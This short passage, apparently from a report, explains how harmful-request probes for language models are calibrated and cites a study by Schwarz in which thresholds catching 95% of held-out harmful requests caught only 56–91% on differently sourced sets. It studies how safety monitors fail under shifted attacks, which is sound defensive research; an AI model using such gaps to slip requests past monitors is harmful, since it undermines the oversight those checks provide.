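Most developers therefore write harmful examples or collect them from people paid to attack the system. This gives them enough examples, but the examples may not resemble future attacks. Schwarz tested this on three models with two stronger types of probe, trained on about 3,000 hand-reviewed requests in 43 categories. Schwarz set thresholds that caught 95% of another 595 harmful requests. On three other sets of matched pairs, the same thresholds caught between 56% and 91% of harmful requests. A sample of 595 is ten times the minimum for a 5% cap, so the shortfall came from differences between the requests, not from too few examples. More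 examples from the same source would have made the 95% figure more precise, but it still would not have held for the new requests.
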